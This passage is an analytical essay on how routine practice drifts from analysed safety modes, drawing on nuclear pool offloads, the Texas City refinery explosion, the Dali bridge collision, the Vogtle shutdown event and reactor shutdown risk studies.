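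Every affected owner either fixed the problem or promised to do so before its next offload. Owners could make some fixes under the NRC's change-control rule, 10 CFR 50.59, but needed a licence amendment for others. The published figures do not separate owners who changed their practice from those who changed their documents.

Another finding was that the safety reports for 18 reactors at ten sites did not reflect the latest licensing information. Staff treated this as an administrative failure because the missing information was elsewhere on the official record. Some of the owners may still have been within the time the rules allow for updates. Millstone 1 was on both lists.

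The staff also found that some plants had weak procedures for ensuring that operations matched the assumptions in the analysis, including how long fuel had to stay in the reactor before workers moved it. A company's analysis could therefore be correct while its procedures did not reliably prevent workers from moving fuel earlier than the analysis assumed. Some plants recalculated the heat load for every outage, while others began doing so, or planned to, only after the survey.

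A few owners had added cooling equipment. One had installed a separate system with two trains, either of which could remove the heat of a full core. Workers there could empty the reactor and service its normal shutdown cooling system at the same time. If one of the new trains failed, the other could still cool the pool during the full-core offloads the plant actually carried out.

### Earlier offloads and shorter outages

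Ibarra and colleagues report that some utilities had cut their outages from 90 days to a target of about 20. They also report that workers at Nine Mile Point Unit 2 in New York finished the offload 35 days after shutdown in the first refuelling outage and 13 days after in the fourth. By the decay-heat formula above, the core would give off about one and a half times as much heat at 13 days as at 35.

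The engineers who calculated these loads did not always pass the results to the control room. Operators at some plants did not know that, after an early full offload, the pool could come close to boiling within 5 to 10 hours of losing cooling.

David Lochbaum, who wrote the UCS letter, was a long-standing critic of pool safety. In 1992 he and another engineer, Donald Prevatte, had reported problems with the pools at Susquehanna, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. Lochbaum argued that shorter outages brought "zero safety gain" and were "entirely driven by profit considerations". His letter cites industry figures showing that the average outage had more than halved since 1990. Ibarra and colleagues support the link between shorter outages and earlier offloads but do not assess the companies' motives.

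Lochbaum also presented the Millstone event report as a case of moving fuel sooner and faster than the safety studies assumed, but the report is better evidence that full-core offloads were mislabelled. Its figures of 150 hours and 10 assemblies an hour are inputs to the new analysis, and the company did not compare them with the 1988 assumptions or mention the length of the outage.

### How fast a pool heats up

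If cooling stops completely, the time a pool takes to warm by a given amount is roughly

*t* = *mc*Δ*T* / *Q*,

where *m* is the mass of water, *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree (about 4,180 joules), Δ*T* is the temperature rise and *Q* is the heat from the fuel. The formula leaves out heat lost to the air and to the concrete, so it slightly understates the time.

Warming 1,000 tonnes of water by 60°C takes about 250 billion joules. Fuel giving off 10 MW supplies that in about 7 hours, and fuel giving off 1 MW in about 70 hours. Ibarra and colleagues did this calculation for two plants, Surry in Virginia and Limerick in Pennsylvania, using the highest heat loads expected and a starting temperature of 100°F (38°C). Putting their data into the formula gives the times they reported.

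| Pool | Water | Heat load | Temperature rise | Time to boiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, low load | 1,000 tonnes | 1 MW | 60°C | 70 hours |
| Illustrative, high load | 1,000 tonnes | 10 MW | 60°C | 7 hours |
| Surry | 2,000 tonnes | 12 MW | 62°C | 12 hours |
| Limerick | 1,130 tonnes | 11 MW | 62°C | 7.4 hours |

Surry and Limerick had similar heat loads, and Limerick's pool would boil sooner mainly because it held less water. The pools would reach a 150°F limit before boiling, after about 5.4 hours at Surry and 3.3 hours at Limerick. Calculations for a recent outage at South Texas showed that boiling would start about 5 hours after a loss of cooling. If workers there had to unload the core mid-cycle, boiling could start in 2 to 3 hours.

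The fuel stays covered for some time after boiling begins, because the water above it has to boil away first and turning water into steam takes far more heat than warming it. Ibarra and colleagues estimated that, if nobody added water, the level would reach the top of the fuel after 79 hours at Surry and 50 hours at Limerick. Operators would therefore have two or three days to find a pump or a hose, although heat and steam could make the work harder.

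An older risk assessment, NRC's *Issue 82* priority ranking from December 1983, had assumed a much longer time before boiling, more than two days even at the design heat load. It noted that a typical refuelling moves a third of the core into the pool. If the starting temperature was the same as at Limerick, the 385,000-gallon pool it considered (about 1,460 tonnes of water) would take two days to boil at a heat load of only about 2 MW. The analysts used the long delay to argue that operators were unlikely to be confused or rushed.

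The same assessment counted the reactor's residual heat removal system as a backup for cooling the pool, with a 1.5% chance of failure. But that system was connected to the pool mainly to help with full-core offloads, so during an offload it may already be providing part of the cooling and be unavailable as a backup.

### The case for full offloads, and the concerns

In announcing the survey results, the NRC said that a full-core offload can benefit safety, particularly by reducing the hazard to workers who do maintenance in or around the reactor vessel. Taylor points out that at a site with one reactor, the offload also means the reactor's safety systems are no longer essential once all the fuel is in the pool.

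The staff also concluded that existing pools, as designed and operated, posed no undue risk to the public. Taylor based a similar finding on several layers of protection, including multiple cooling systems and multiple ways to add water, and on the low risk estimates in the few available studies. The NRC objected that some owners had not analysed and documented full offloads before adopting them.

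Operating experience broadly supports the staff's confidence. In more than 12 years of US records, Ibarra and colleagues found 56 actual losses of pool cooling but no reports of a pool approaching boiling. The largest temperature increase was 50°F (28°C), which brought the water to 140°F (60°C). Losses of cooling that warmed a pool by more than 20°F (11°C) occurred two or three times per 1,000 reactor-years.

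Two incidents happened with a full core in the pool. At Millstone Unit 2 in July 1992, 37 days after shutdown, a power loss stopped the cooling, and staff accidentally drained about 10,000 gallons while trying to restore it. The water warmed by 4°F (2°C). At Cooper in October 1995, a cable opened a submerged valve, and the falling water level stopped both cooling pumps. Staff restarted one in about three minutes and observed no rise in temperature. Both incidents ended well partly because staff had time to respond, but the trend towards earlier offloads was reducing that time. Because the record includes many slower outages, it may make the newer practice look safer than it was.

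The staff also found that some plants took pool cooling equipment, or the systems supporting it, out of service for maintenance during refuelling outages. The survey team found no specific breach, but the practice could remove redundancy when the heat load was highest. According to Taylor, seven reactors had no on-site power supply for any system able to cool the pool. This matters because 39 of the 56 losses of cooling began when the pumps lost electrical power.

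Shared buildings weaken the argument that an empty reactor is safer. While one reactor's core is in the pool, its neighbour may be running and still need its safety systems. If the pool lost cooling, it could reach high temperatures in 4 to 10 hours, and its steam could reach those systems through shared ventilation or open passages. Taylor identified up to seven sites with this combination of features, in addition to Susquehanna, where Lochbaum and Prevatte had raised the issue. He judged that the sites' cooling systems and operating limits made immediate action unnecessary, but he planned detailed reviews.

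NRC staff reported that the refuelling periods they examined at Susquehanna accounted for most of the estimated frequency of near-boiling in the pool, although refuelling takes up a small part of each operating cycle. The average risk over a year can therefore be low even when most of it falls in a few weeks.

### What was documentary and what was physical

The 18 reactors with outdated safety reports had a documentation problem. The information existed, and updating the reports would not change pool temperatures. Of the 15 reactors with a potential conflict, Millstone 1 also had a physical problem, because its engineers calculated that a full-core offload with one failure would exceed a design limit. The survey did not publish a similar calculation for each of the other 14, so being on that list does not show that a reactor's pool would have overheated.

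Exceeding Millstone's 150°F limit, the design maximum for the pool's steel liner, would not in itself have damaged the fuel either. Taylor explains that a US concrete code sets the same limit for long-term exposure but allows 350°F (177°C) for short periods in accidents. Concrete warms slowly, and evaporation keeps the pool's surface at or below about 212°F (100°C). The fuel's metal tubes stay intact without pumped cooling as long as operators replace the lost water. High temperatures could still strain the liner, damage the filters that purify the water and make the area difficult to work in.

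The staff also concluded that every US pool could lose one cooling pump for a long time without the whole pool boiling. With spare or redundant pumps, each pool could keep 50% to 100% of its full heat removal capacity. A single pump failure is therefore unlikely to cause a disaster, but this conclusion does not cover a power cut that stops all the pumps.

Taylor listed plants with weaker cooling arrangements, including those with limited heat removal, no on-site power for pool cooling, rarely used backup systems or shared buildings. None of the 15 reactors appears in those four categories, although Cooper and Millstone 1 are listed among plants with limited instruments for detecting a loss of cooling. In this case, a conflict with the licensing basis was a poor indicator of which pools had the weakest cooling.

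The uneven history of the criteria helps explain this. NRC staff concluded that compliance with design limits did not reflect a consistent margin of safety, because reviewers had accepted different designs and assumptions over the years. Taylor criticised a system that applied stringent limits to reactors with more capable cooling. A plant with strong cooling and a precise safety report could be out of compliance when a plant with weaker cooling and a vague report was not.

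The documents still mattered because the "emergency" label meant nobody had to analyse Millstone's usual practice assuming a failure. Once engineers did so, they saw that the plant needed controls on when and how workers moved the fuel. The November 1995 amendment therefore made the full offload a normal practice and set conditions the company had to meet before refuelling could begin.

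## How routine practice moves away from the analysed mode

Millstone's owner reported in 1993 that full-core offloads were typical there, but not when they had become so. People rarely decide to leave a safety analysis behind. They solve a small problem, the solution works, and they keep using it. Safety researchers often call this process drift, and it tends to go through five steps. With the invented cooling tank, it might happen like this:

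1. Staff have a local problem. A delivery arrives early, and they have nowhere to keep hot material for the ten days that the safety case assumes.
2. They find a workaround. A supervisor lets them load the tank after four days, just this once.
3. They repeat it without harm. The water stays below its limit, so other supervisors do the same when they are short of space.
4. They forget that it was an exception. People leave, and their replacements learn that material goes into the tank after four days.
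5. Nobody reopens the analysis. Engineers review the safety case every few years, but they check the calculation for 5 MW, which is still correct.

Staff can move away from the analysed mode without being careless. If they load early once a year, and each early loading carries the 1% risk assumed earlier, they have an 82% chance of going twenty years without overheating the tank. During those years, their experience would look the same as if the practice were safe.

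### Four accounts of drift

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described everyday work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation loses too much money, staff have more work than they will accept, or the work is no longer safe. In his account, drift occurs because managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier methods, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

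Staff feel costs and workload every day, but they may be unable to see how close they are to an accident. Rasmussen argued that layers of protection make this harder to see, because a crew that weakens one layer notices no effect while the others hold. The crew's safety margin may also depend on what other crews have done to the other layers.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces the history of the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. A leak past these seals destroyed Challenger in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals, but engineers found damage after a flight in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the remaining margin was enough for flights to continue. As later flights brought more damage, they examined the problem many times and accepted a wider range of damage. Vaughan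 called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers mostly followed NASA's rules, so "deviance" here means departure from the performance they had originally expected.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, studied what happens when several groups adapt separately. His *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The written rules required fighters to check the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered it, but helicopter crews had long been entering earlier and staying on a different radio frequency from the fighters. These habits caused no trouble while the two groups had little to do with each other. When they met, the fighter pilots assumed that everyone else was still following the original rules. Snook calls this gradual separation of local practice from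 written procedure "practical drift".

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sees the gap as present from the first day. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he distinguishes work as designers and managers imagine it from work as people actually do it. No procedure can foresee every condition, so staff constantly adjust. These adjustments are the main reason that work usually succeeds, but they occasionally combine to cause a failure.

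These accounts lead an investigator to look for different things:

| Account | Why practice departs from the plan | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Pressure to save money and effort | Changes that repeatedly make work cheaper or easier |
| Vaughan | Experts accept one anomaly after another | Formal reviews that widen the acceptable range |
| Snook | Separate groups adapt to local conditions | Groups that rely on outdated beliefs about each other |
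| Hollnagel | Real conditions never quite match the plan | The same adjustments in successful and failed work |

The accounts also differ on the five steps. The engineers Vaughan studied reopened the analysis repeatedly, so reviews do not always prevent drift. Hollnagel would question whether practice ever matched the plan. If it never did, an investigator trying to find when staff departed from the plan may be looking for something that never happened.

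### High liquid levels at the Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit with a 170-foot (52-metre) distillation tower, which separated liquid hydrocarbons into lighter and heavier parts. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), under the written procedure operators were to fill the bottom of the tower until the level transmitter read 50%, a height of about 6.5 feet (2 metres). The transmitter covered only a 5-foot band within the lowest 9 feet. Once the liquid rose above that band, operators had no ready way to tell how much was in the tower.

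Investigators examined computer records of 19 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the one that ended in the explosion. The level rose above the transmitter's range in 15 of them, including 14 of the 18 before the accident, and stayed there for more than an hour in eight. The level stayed within the transmitter's range and the pressure within its alarm limits in only one start-up.

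The liquid level in the tower swung widely during most start-ups, and a low level could damage the unit's furnace and delay the work. Operators told investigators that they often filled the tower past the transmitter's range, and controlled the outlet valve by hand, to make the swings less severe. They knew that a low level was dangerous but seemed unaware that overfilling was dangerous too.

The alarm records support their account. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm went off 65 times and was active for more than 50 hours, while the low-level alarm went off nine times and was active for slightly more than five hours. The low alarm, set at 35%, was closer to the 50% target than the high alarm, set at 72%, so it should have sounded more often if the level had varied evenly around the target. These totals are good evidence that operators had a deliberate habit of running the level high,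 but they do not show whether the habit was growing. Operators may have been running just as high in 2000 as in 2005.

The habit was only one cause of the explosion. On the day, operators fed liquid into the tower for three hours without letting any out, because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full. The transmitter was also wrongly calibrated. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it showed a level of 7.9 feet (2.4 metres) and falling, when the liquid had reached 158 feet (48 metres). The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read. Liquid eventually overflowed into the pressure relief system and out of a stack, and the vapour ignited. The 15 people killed were all contractors in or near trailers close by.

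The habit of deliberately filling the tower past 72% made the working alarm at that level useless. The alarm was on throughout the start-up, but operators expected it to be. A separate alarm at about 78% should also have sounded during the night shift, but it failed. Operations staff did not know its set-point, so they were less likely to notice that it should have gone off.

A tower can also overfill without any such habit. In December 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a start-up because a newly installed level transmitter had failed and the outlet valve was closed. At Texas City, the habit therefore seems to have removed a safeguard, and the closed outlet explains more of why the tower filled.

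### Why procedures and reviews missed the habit

BP had several systems that could have detected the habit. Managers certified the start-up procedure as up to date every year, even though it had no method for handling the level swings. Operators could mark any step "not applicable" and do something else instead. The procedure's opening lines described it as a guide. Engineers and supervisors could look up records of past start-ups on the computer system, but they told investigators that they had not known about the deviations.

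BP also had a management-of-change policy, under which staff had to assess the hazards before revising a start-up procedure or deliberately running equipment outside its safe limits. But nobody had set an upper limit for the tower's level, so an operator could fill the tower past the transmitter's range without crossing a limit that required a review. The refinery's computerised system for recording departures from operating limits also had no upper limit for the level. Nobody had activated the system's reporting feature either, so managers would not have received reports even if there had been a limit.

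Missing limits are only part of the explanation, because BP also failed to follow up on plainly abnormal events. In two start-ups after the beginning of 2003, the pressure exceeded the relief valve settings and probably opened the valves, but BP investigated neither event. In 1994, when Amoco still owned the refinery, another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty transmitter gave operators misleading readings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted eight serious incidents involving the unit's relief system from 1994 to 2004, of which the owners investigated three.

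Staffing was a clearer mismatch between analysis and practice. A 2001 hazard review had called for two control-room operators at any planned start-up, but management did not apply this to the tower. On the day of the explosion, one operator was running three process units as well as the start-up. BP had estimated that the three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when they were running steadily.

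BP argued that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. It may well have, since the procedure included opening the valve that sent heavy liquid to storage. But managers had allowed so many departures from the procedure that they had little reason to expect operators to follow it exactly. The investigators point to what the psychologist James Reason called "necessary violations", where staff have to depart from a procedure to get the job done. Running above the transmitter's range may not have been necessary, because one start-up stayed within the limits.

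Rasmussen's account fits the staffing and training better than it fits the high levels. In 1999, BP's executives in London called for a 25% cut in fixed costs, and the refinery agreed to reduce training. The training department's budget had halved by 2004. The operators who ran the tower high were trying to protect the furnace as well as finish on time, so efficiency was only part of their motive. Hollnagel's account explains their behaviour well, since they were making up for a procedure that did not deal with the swings. Texas City had nothing like the repeated engineering reviews that Vaughan found at NASA. Nobody in charge appears to have looked at the high levels, so they were never formally accepted.

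### The Dali's two blackouts

The container ship Dali lost power twice while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and then struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Six highway workers died when the bridge collapsed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found a different cause for each blackout. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) gives the following sequence:

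| Time | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 01:25:00 | First blackout: the low-voltage network lost power | A loose signal wire caused a breaker to open |
| 01:25:08 | The main engine shut down | Its cooling pumps had lost power |
| 01:25:58 | Low-voltage power returned | The ship's electrician closed the breakers by hand |
| About 01:27:02 | Fuel pressure to the generators fell, leading to the second blackout | The pump supplying their fuel had not restarted |
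| 01:29:09 | The ship struck the bridge | It still had no propulsion |

The wire was loose because a badly placed label had kept it from going fully into its terminal. This fault was unrelated to how the crew supplied fuel. The NTSB named the loose wire and the resulting loss of power as the probable cause of the accident.

The second blackout happened because the crew, as a workaround, was using a flushing pump to supply fuel to the two generators in use. The ship's designers had intended that pump for clearing old fuel out of the pipes during maintenance. The generators had their own supply and booster pumps, with a spare that would start automatically if fuel pressure dropped, and whichever pumps had been running would restart by themselves after a power cut. The flushing pump had no spare and no automatic restart, so someone had to go down two decks in near-total darkness with a flashlight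 to restart it.

The flushing pump ran on the low-voltage network, so it stopped when the loose wire caused the first blackout. The generators kept running on the remaining fuel pressure. Low-voltage power came back after 58 seconds, but the pump stayed off, and about a minute later the generators ran short of fuel. The NTSB concluded that the second blackout probably would not have happened if the crew had been using the proper pumps.

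The history follows the five steps closely. The crew believed the proper pumps and their pipes held old fuel, which might break emissions rules in some areas and contain bacterial growth. Cleaning them would have taken days, and the previous chief engineer said his workload left no time for it. The flushing pump was already in use when he joined the ship in September 2023 and when his successor joined in January 2024, and both kept using it. The crew had relied on it alone for at least seven months before the accident.

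Crew turnover made it easy to forget that using the flushing pump was an exception. Every engineer was on a first contract with the Dali. As is usual in shipping, they learned how the ship ran from their predecessors' notes, maintenance records and old emails, where the flushing pump would have appeared as the normal arrangement. Returning to the proper pumps may also have become harder the longer fuel sat in the unused pipes.

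The ship's operator, Synergy Marine, had regular chances to notice the practice. Its staff ashore were in touch with the ship at least daily and inspected it twice a year, usually for a week or more. Their checklist covered the proper pumps but not the flushing pump. An inspection report from August 2023 included a photograph of the flushing pump's gauges showing pressure. In January 2024, the previous chief engineer wrote in an email that the proper pumps were not in use, and he copied in the ship's technical manager. The NTSB nevertheless found that managers had been unaware of the practice, and called Synergy's oversight inadequate.

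The crew had also seen the workaround fail. On 25 March, a mistake during maintenance in port cut the power. A standby generator started, but nobody restarted the flushing pump in time, so after about five minutes the generator lost fuel pressure and the ship blacked out again. The Dali left port hours later, still using the same pump.

### How much the flushing pump mattered

The main engine had already stopped when the flushing pump caused a blackout, so the proper pumps would not have kept it running, but they might have given the crew more time to restart it. The engine's cooling pumps were due to restart 45 seconds after low-voltage power returned, or at about 01:26:43. Fuel pressure to the generators fell roughly 20 seconds later. With steady power, the crew would have had nearly two and a half minutes between the cooling pumps' restart and the collision.

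That might still have been too little time to restart the engine and steer a large ship away from the pier. The NTSB made no finding that the proper pumps would have saved the bridge, but Justice Department prosecutors allege that with them the ship would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge.

This allegation is part of a criminal case, unsealed on 12 May 2026, against two companies and a shore-based superintendent, according to EPA's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that the superintendent falsely told investigators he had not known about the flushing pump. Synergy told CBS News that the allegations were baseless and inconsistent with the findings of the specialists in the NTSB investigation.

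The dispute also matters for theories of drift. If managers did not know, the Dali case is a good example of a local practice that the people responsible for safety failed to see. If prosecutors are right that someone knew and hid it, the later part of the case is concealment, and better inspection checklists would have helped less than the NTSB report suggests.

Of the four accounts, Rasmussen's seems to fit the Dali best, because the flushing pump saved several days of work for a crew that said it was already too busy. Snook's also fits in part. ClassNK, the society that certified the ship, told investigators that a pump without automatic restart could not be considered for this job. ClassNK and the people who ran the ship were therefore relying on different fuel systems.

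### The case for adaptation

"Drift" is arguably just an unflattering name for the adjustments that keep complex systems working. Because procedures are incomplete and equipment breaks, people have to improvise. Rasmussen pointed out that workers can stage a strike by following every rule to the letter. Removing all local adjustments from a refinery or a ship might well make it less safe.

Both accidents offer some support for this. At Texas City, the procedure gave operators no way to deal with level swings that could damage the furnace. On the Dali, the crew worked out in the dark which part of the network had failed and restored it in under a minute, a response the NTSB called timely. The full-core offload at Millstone also departed from the safety report, and the NRC thought the practice could benefit safety.

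Hindsight makes ordinary adjustments look worse, because an investigator who works backwards from an explosion tends to see every departure from the procedure as a step towards it. But operators had run the Texas City tower above the transmitter's range in 14 earlier start-ups without an explosion. Had someone opened the outlet valve in time on 23 March, that start-up would probably have gone uninvestigated too. Likewise, at least one other Synergy ship had used a flushing pump in this way, at least occasionally. Accident reports are a poor guide to how often such practices cause harm, because investigators rarely write about the times when no accident followed.

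The word "drift" also implies that practice once matched the analysed mode, which it may never have done. The Texas City records begin in April 2000 and do not establish that start-ups had ever followed the procedure. The Dali chief engineers' accounts show only that the flushing pump was in use by September 2023.

So a departure from procedure is, on its own, weak evidence of danger. But the objection does not show that these practices look dangerous only in hindsight, because anyone could have worked out before the accident that the flushing pump had no spare and would not restart by itself. When investigators asked one of Synergy's technical managers whether the pump was acceptable as the main source of fuel, he said no, because there was only one. He said this after the accident, but his reasoning did not depend on knowing about it.

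### What would separate harmful drift from useful adaptation

The most direct evidence is what happens in each mode when something fails. An analyst can list the protections that the safety analysis relies on and check which remain in the mode that staff actually use. The analyst can do this without waiting for an accident or estimating how likely one is. The Dali's crew had given up both the spare pump and the automatic restart. At Texas City, operators routinely set off the high-level alarm during start-up. A useful adaptation would keep the protections or replace them with others at least as good.

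Records of routine work can show whether a departure is systematic. Ordinary variation should fall on both sides of a target, whereas the Texas City alarms were mostly on one side. Drift in the strict sense should also show a trend, such as the move to earlier offloads at Nine Mile Point. Either pattern shows that the practice has become a mode of its own and needs analysis, but neither proves harm. Staff may favour one side because the other is more dangerous, and a trend may stop well short of the limit.

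It also helps to ask staff what could go wrong. If they can name the hazard their workaround creates and say when they would stop using it, they are probably managing the risk. The Texas City operators understood the hazard they were avoiding much better than the one they were creating. Asking them during any of the earlier start-ups would have revealed this.

How staff respond to a near miss is further evidence of whether they are adapting well. If they are, they should change the practice or at least investigate it. BP did neither after two earlier start-ups in which pressure probably opened the relief valves. The Dali's crew had less than a day to react to the blackout in port, so their failure to change pumps is weaker evidence. Synergy's response to the collision is stronger evidence. One technical manager told the crews he oversaw to stop relying on flushing pumps alone, but by November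 2025, some 20 months after the collision, the company had still not made this a formal policy.

Staff should also be able to return to the analysed mode. A crew that can switch back to the proper pumps in minutes can use the workaround when it helps and stop using it before entering a narrow channel. The Dali's crew could not do this because switching back took several days.

Comparing outcomes would best address the problem of hindsight. A company with many ships could compare blackouts and recovery times between those that use the flushing pump and those that do not, including voyages on which nothing happened. Blackouts are more common than collisions, so a difference would show up sooner. The Texas City records covered every start-up over five years, as this kind of comparison requires, but only four of the 19 stayed within the transmitter's range, which is too few to be useful.

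Where there are too few events to count, engineers could judge descriptions of real operating practices without knowing which had ended in accidents. Hindsight would be a poor explanation for the criticism of the flushing pump if they picked it out as readily as the investigators did. If they judged it acceptable, the hindsight objection would be much stronger.

The evidence may also favour keeping part of a practice. Running the Texas City tower with a high liquid level reduced the risk to the furnace but hid how full the tower was. Henry Kister, a distillation specialist cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, recommends additional level instruments that read above the range of the main ones. With a working instrument like this, operators could have kept a higher level and still seen that the tower was filling.

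## How much an unanalysed mode adds to risk and when evidence carries over

An unanalysed mode can add almost nothing to a system's total risk, or it can supply most of it. That depends on how much time the system spends in the mode and how likely an accident is while it is there. For a system with several modes, the yearly accident rate is

*R* = Σ *f*ₘ*r*ₘ,

where *f*ₘ is the share of time in mode *m* and *r*ₘ is the accident rate the system would have if it stayed in that mode all year.

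Suppose a plant spends 90% of its time in a mode with an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, and 10% in a mode with a rate of 1 in 10,000. The first mode contributes 0.9 and the second 1.0 to a total of 1.9 in 100,000 a year, so the rarer mode accounts for about 53% of the risk. Analysts who studied only the first mode would report 1 in 100,000, about half the true figure.

Labelling a routine mode "emergency" can make it look rare, which has a similar effect. If analysts assumed the plant spent 1% of its time in the second mode, they would calculate a total of 1.09 in 100,000 and put that mode's share at 9%.

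A mode that takes up a share *f* of the time accounts for half the risk when it is (1 − *f*)/*f* times as dangerous per hour as the rest of operation. A mode used 10% of the time would have to be 9 times as dangerous, and one used 1% of the time 99 times. Engineers can therefore often dismiss a very rare mode without knowing its accident rate precisely, provided they are sure it is rare.

The formula leaves out accidents caused by switching between modes. To include them, analysts multiply the number of switches in a year by the chance of an accident at each one, and add the result to the formula.

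### Why early reactor studies looked only at full power

Nuclear reactors are a good test of the formula because they have one dominant mode and several rare ones. The first complete probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power appeared in the US in 1975. Most later assessments considered only accidents that begin at full power, according to *Evaluation of severe accident risk during mid-loop operation at Surry unit-1*, a study of a Virginia reactor.

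The value of *r* for shutdown may not be small, because it depends partly on the equipment and people available to deal with a fault, and staff take equipment apart during an outage. It was still reasonable to expect both *f* and *r* to be small, since a reactor spends most of the year at power and its fuel gives off far less heat once it has shut down.

The rules were also looser during outages. NRC's *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993) reports that plants could have fewer operators on duty and less safety equipment ready during cold shutdown and refuelling than at full power. The agency's fire protection criteria did not cover the systems that remove heat from a reactor during an outage. The industry standard for training simulators left out operation with the lid off the reactor vessel, so operators could qualify without practising for that state.

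### The loss of power at Vogtle

On 20 March 1990, Unit 1 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was about four weeks into a refuelling outage. Its operators had drained the cooling system until the large pipes connected to the reactor were about half full, a state called mid-loop operation. This lets workers open equipment higher up, but it leaves much less water to absorb heat if cooling stops.

Each of the unit's two vital electrical networks normally had its own transformer, which supplied power from outside the plant, and its own emergency diesel generator. Staff had taken one transformer out of service and dismantled one diesel generator, and both networks were running on the other transformer. The equipment and personnel hatches were open in the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

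NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-25* (1990), a preliminary account, describes what happened next:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 09:20 | A truck backed into a support column for the power line, and both vital networks lost power. The remaining diesel started but stopped after 80 seconds |
| About 18 minutes after the first start | Operators got the diesel to start again, but it stopped after 70 seconds |
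| 09:40 | Operators declared a site area emergency |
| 09:56 | Operators started the diesel by hand in a way that bypassed most of its automatic stops, and it kept running |
| 11:03 | Staff finished closing the containment |

Over 36 minutes without vital power, the reactor's cooling water warmed from 90°F to 136°F (32°C to 58°C). At that rate, it would have started to boil about an hour later. If power had failed three days after shutdown instead of four weeks, the fuel would have given off roughly twice as much heat, according to the decay-heat formula, and operators would have had about half as long before the water boiled.

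Vogtle nominally had spare equipment, but in this mode one damaged power line and one unreliable diesel were enough to stop the cooling. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #45* adds that a sensor on the diesel's cooling system shut the diesel down, and that this sensor had failed 69 times since 1985. The plant's non-vital network had power throughout, but operators had no procedure for connecting it to the vital network, and no regulation required them to have one.

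The NRC warned that plants meeting only the minimum requirements had considerable freedom to take equipment out of service during shutdown. Operators who wanted to restart quickly might work on both halves of a redundant system at once.

### What regulators found after Vogtle

The accident led NRC staff to study shutdown more widely. They concluded that the public had been adequately protected, but that the weaknesses they found came mainly from "the false premise that 'shutdown' means 'safe'".

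The staff visited 11 sites and found that vehicles had hit equipment at plants other than Vogtle. Transformers and their supports had impact marks, and a number of fences were damaged. Every site had concrete-filled pipes protecting its fire hydrants, but at many sites important transformers a few feet away had none. Anyone with a padlock key, including people from other companies, could enter some of the switchyards, where the outside power lines arrive.

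The NRC study was meant to correct the focus on full power, but it covered only conditions with fuel in the reactor vessel and explicitly left out fuel in storage pools. It therefore did not cover the period of a full-core offload when all the fuel is in the pool.

Two French risk studies published in 1990 covered every reactor state, including shutdown, which no available foreign study did at the time, according to *Développement et utilisation des études probabilistes de sûreté*, a handbook chapter from the French nuclear safety authority, ASNR. One study covered the country's standard 900 MW reactors and the other a 1,300 MW reactor at Paluel. Both estimated how often the core would melt but left out fires and earthquakes.

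The studies revealed two outage accident sequences whose importance analysts had underestimated, according to IPSN's *A probabilistic safety assessment of the standard French 900MWe pressurized water reactor* (1990). Neither account gives the share of core damage from shutdown. A Federal Register notice (1994) says French and Swedish evaluations supported the NRC's view that shutdown could account for "a fairly substantial fraction" of the total.

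### The share of risk that comes from shutdown

US studies gave widely different figures. Core damage here means serious overheating of the fuel. The rates below are per 100,000 reactor-years and account for the share of the year spent in each mode.

| Plant and study | Shutdown modes included | Shutdown rate | Full-power rate | Shutdown share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabrook, from its owner's analysis | Hot shutdown, cold shutdown and refuelling | 4.5 | 11 | 29% |
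| Surry, early result in NRC | Mainly mid-loop | 3.4 | 4.0 | 46% |
| Surry, final result | Mid-loop only | 0.5 | 4.0 | 11% |

Each share is the shutdown rate divided by the sum of the shutdown and full-power rates. The early Surry share combines the preliminary shutdown figure with the full-power estimate that the final study used.

*Risk Contribution from Low Power and Shutdown of a Pressurized Water Reactor*, by Chu and Pratt, gives figures that fit the formula directly. Surry spent 6.64% of the year in mid-loop, where the core damage rate was 7.62 in 100,000 a year, so mid-loop contributed 0.506 in 100,000 a year. The corresponding full-power estimate was 4.01 in 100,000. Core damage was therefore nearly twice as likely per hour in mid-loop as at full power, but mid-loop contributed only about a ninth of the combined total.

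The large drop from the early estimate seems to come mostly from a better treatment of decay heat. Chu and Pratt divided mid-loop operation into periods by time since shutdown, and they say the estimate could have been ten times higher without this step. For one mid-loop stage of a refuelling outage, the core damage rate was about 100 in 100,000 a year between 13 and 75 hours after shutdown, which is about 25 times the rate at full power. After 32 days it was about 1.9 in 100,000 a year, which is lower than the rate at full power.

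This complicates the case for shorter outages. A plant that spends half as long in mid-loop halves *f*, but it may reach mid-loop sooner after shutdown, when *r* is much higher. Entering the mode also adds some risk, however long the plant stays in it. About a tenth of Surry's mid-loop figure came from accidents in which operators drained too much water while entering mid-loop. Chu and Pratt counted these once for each entry.

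The share also changes with the kind of accident. The 11% covers only accidents that start with equipment failures or human errors inside the plant. For fires, the core damage frequency in mid-loop was comparable to that at full power, even though the plant spends much less time in mid-loop. The cables for the equipment needed in mid-loop ran close together in a few places, so one fire could disable almost all of that equipment.

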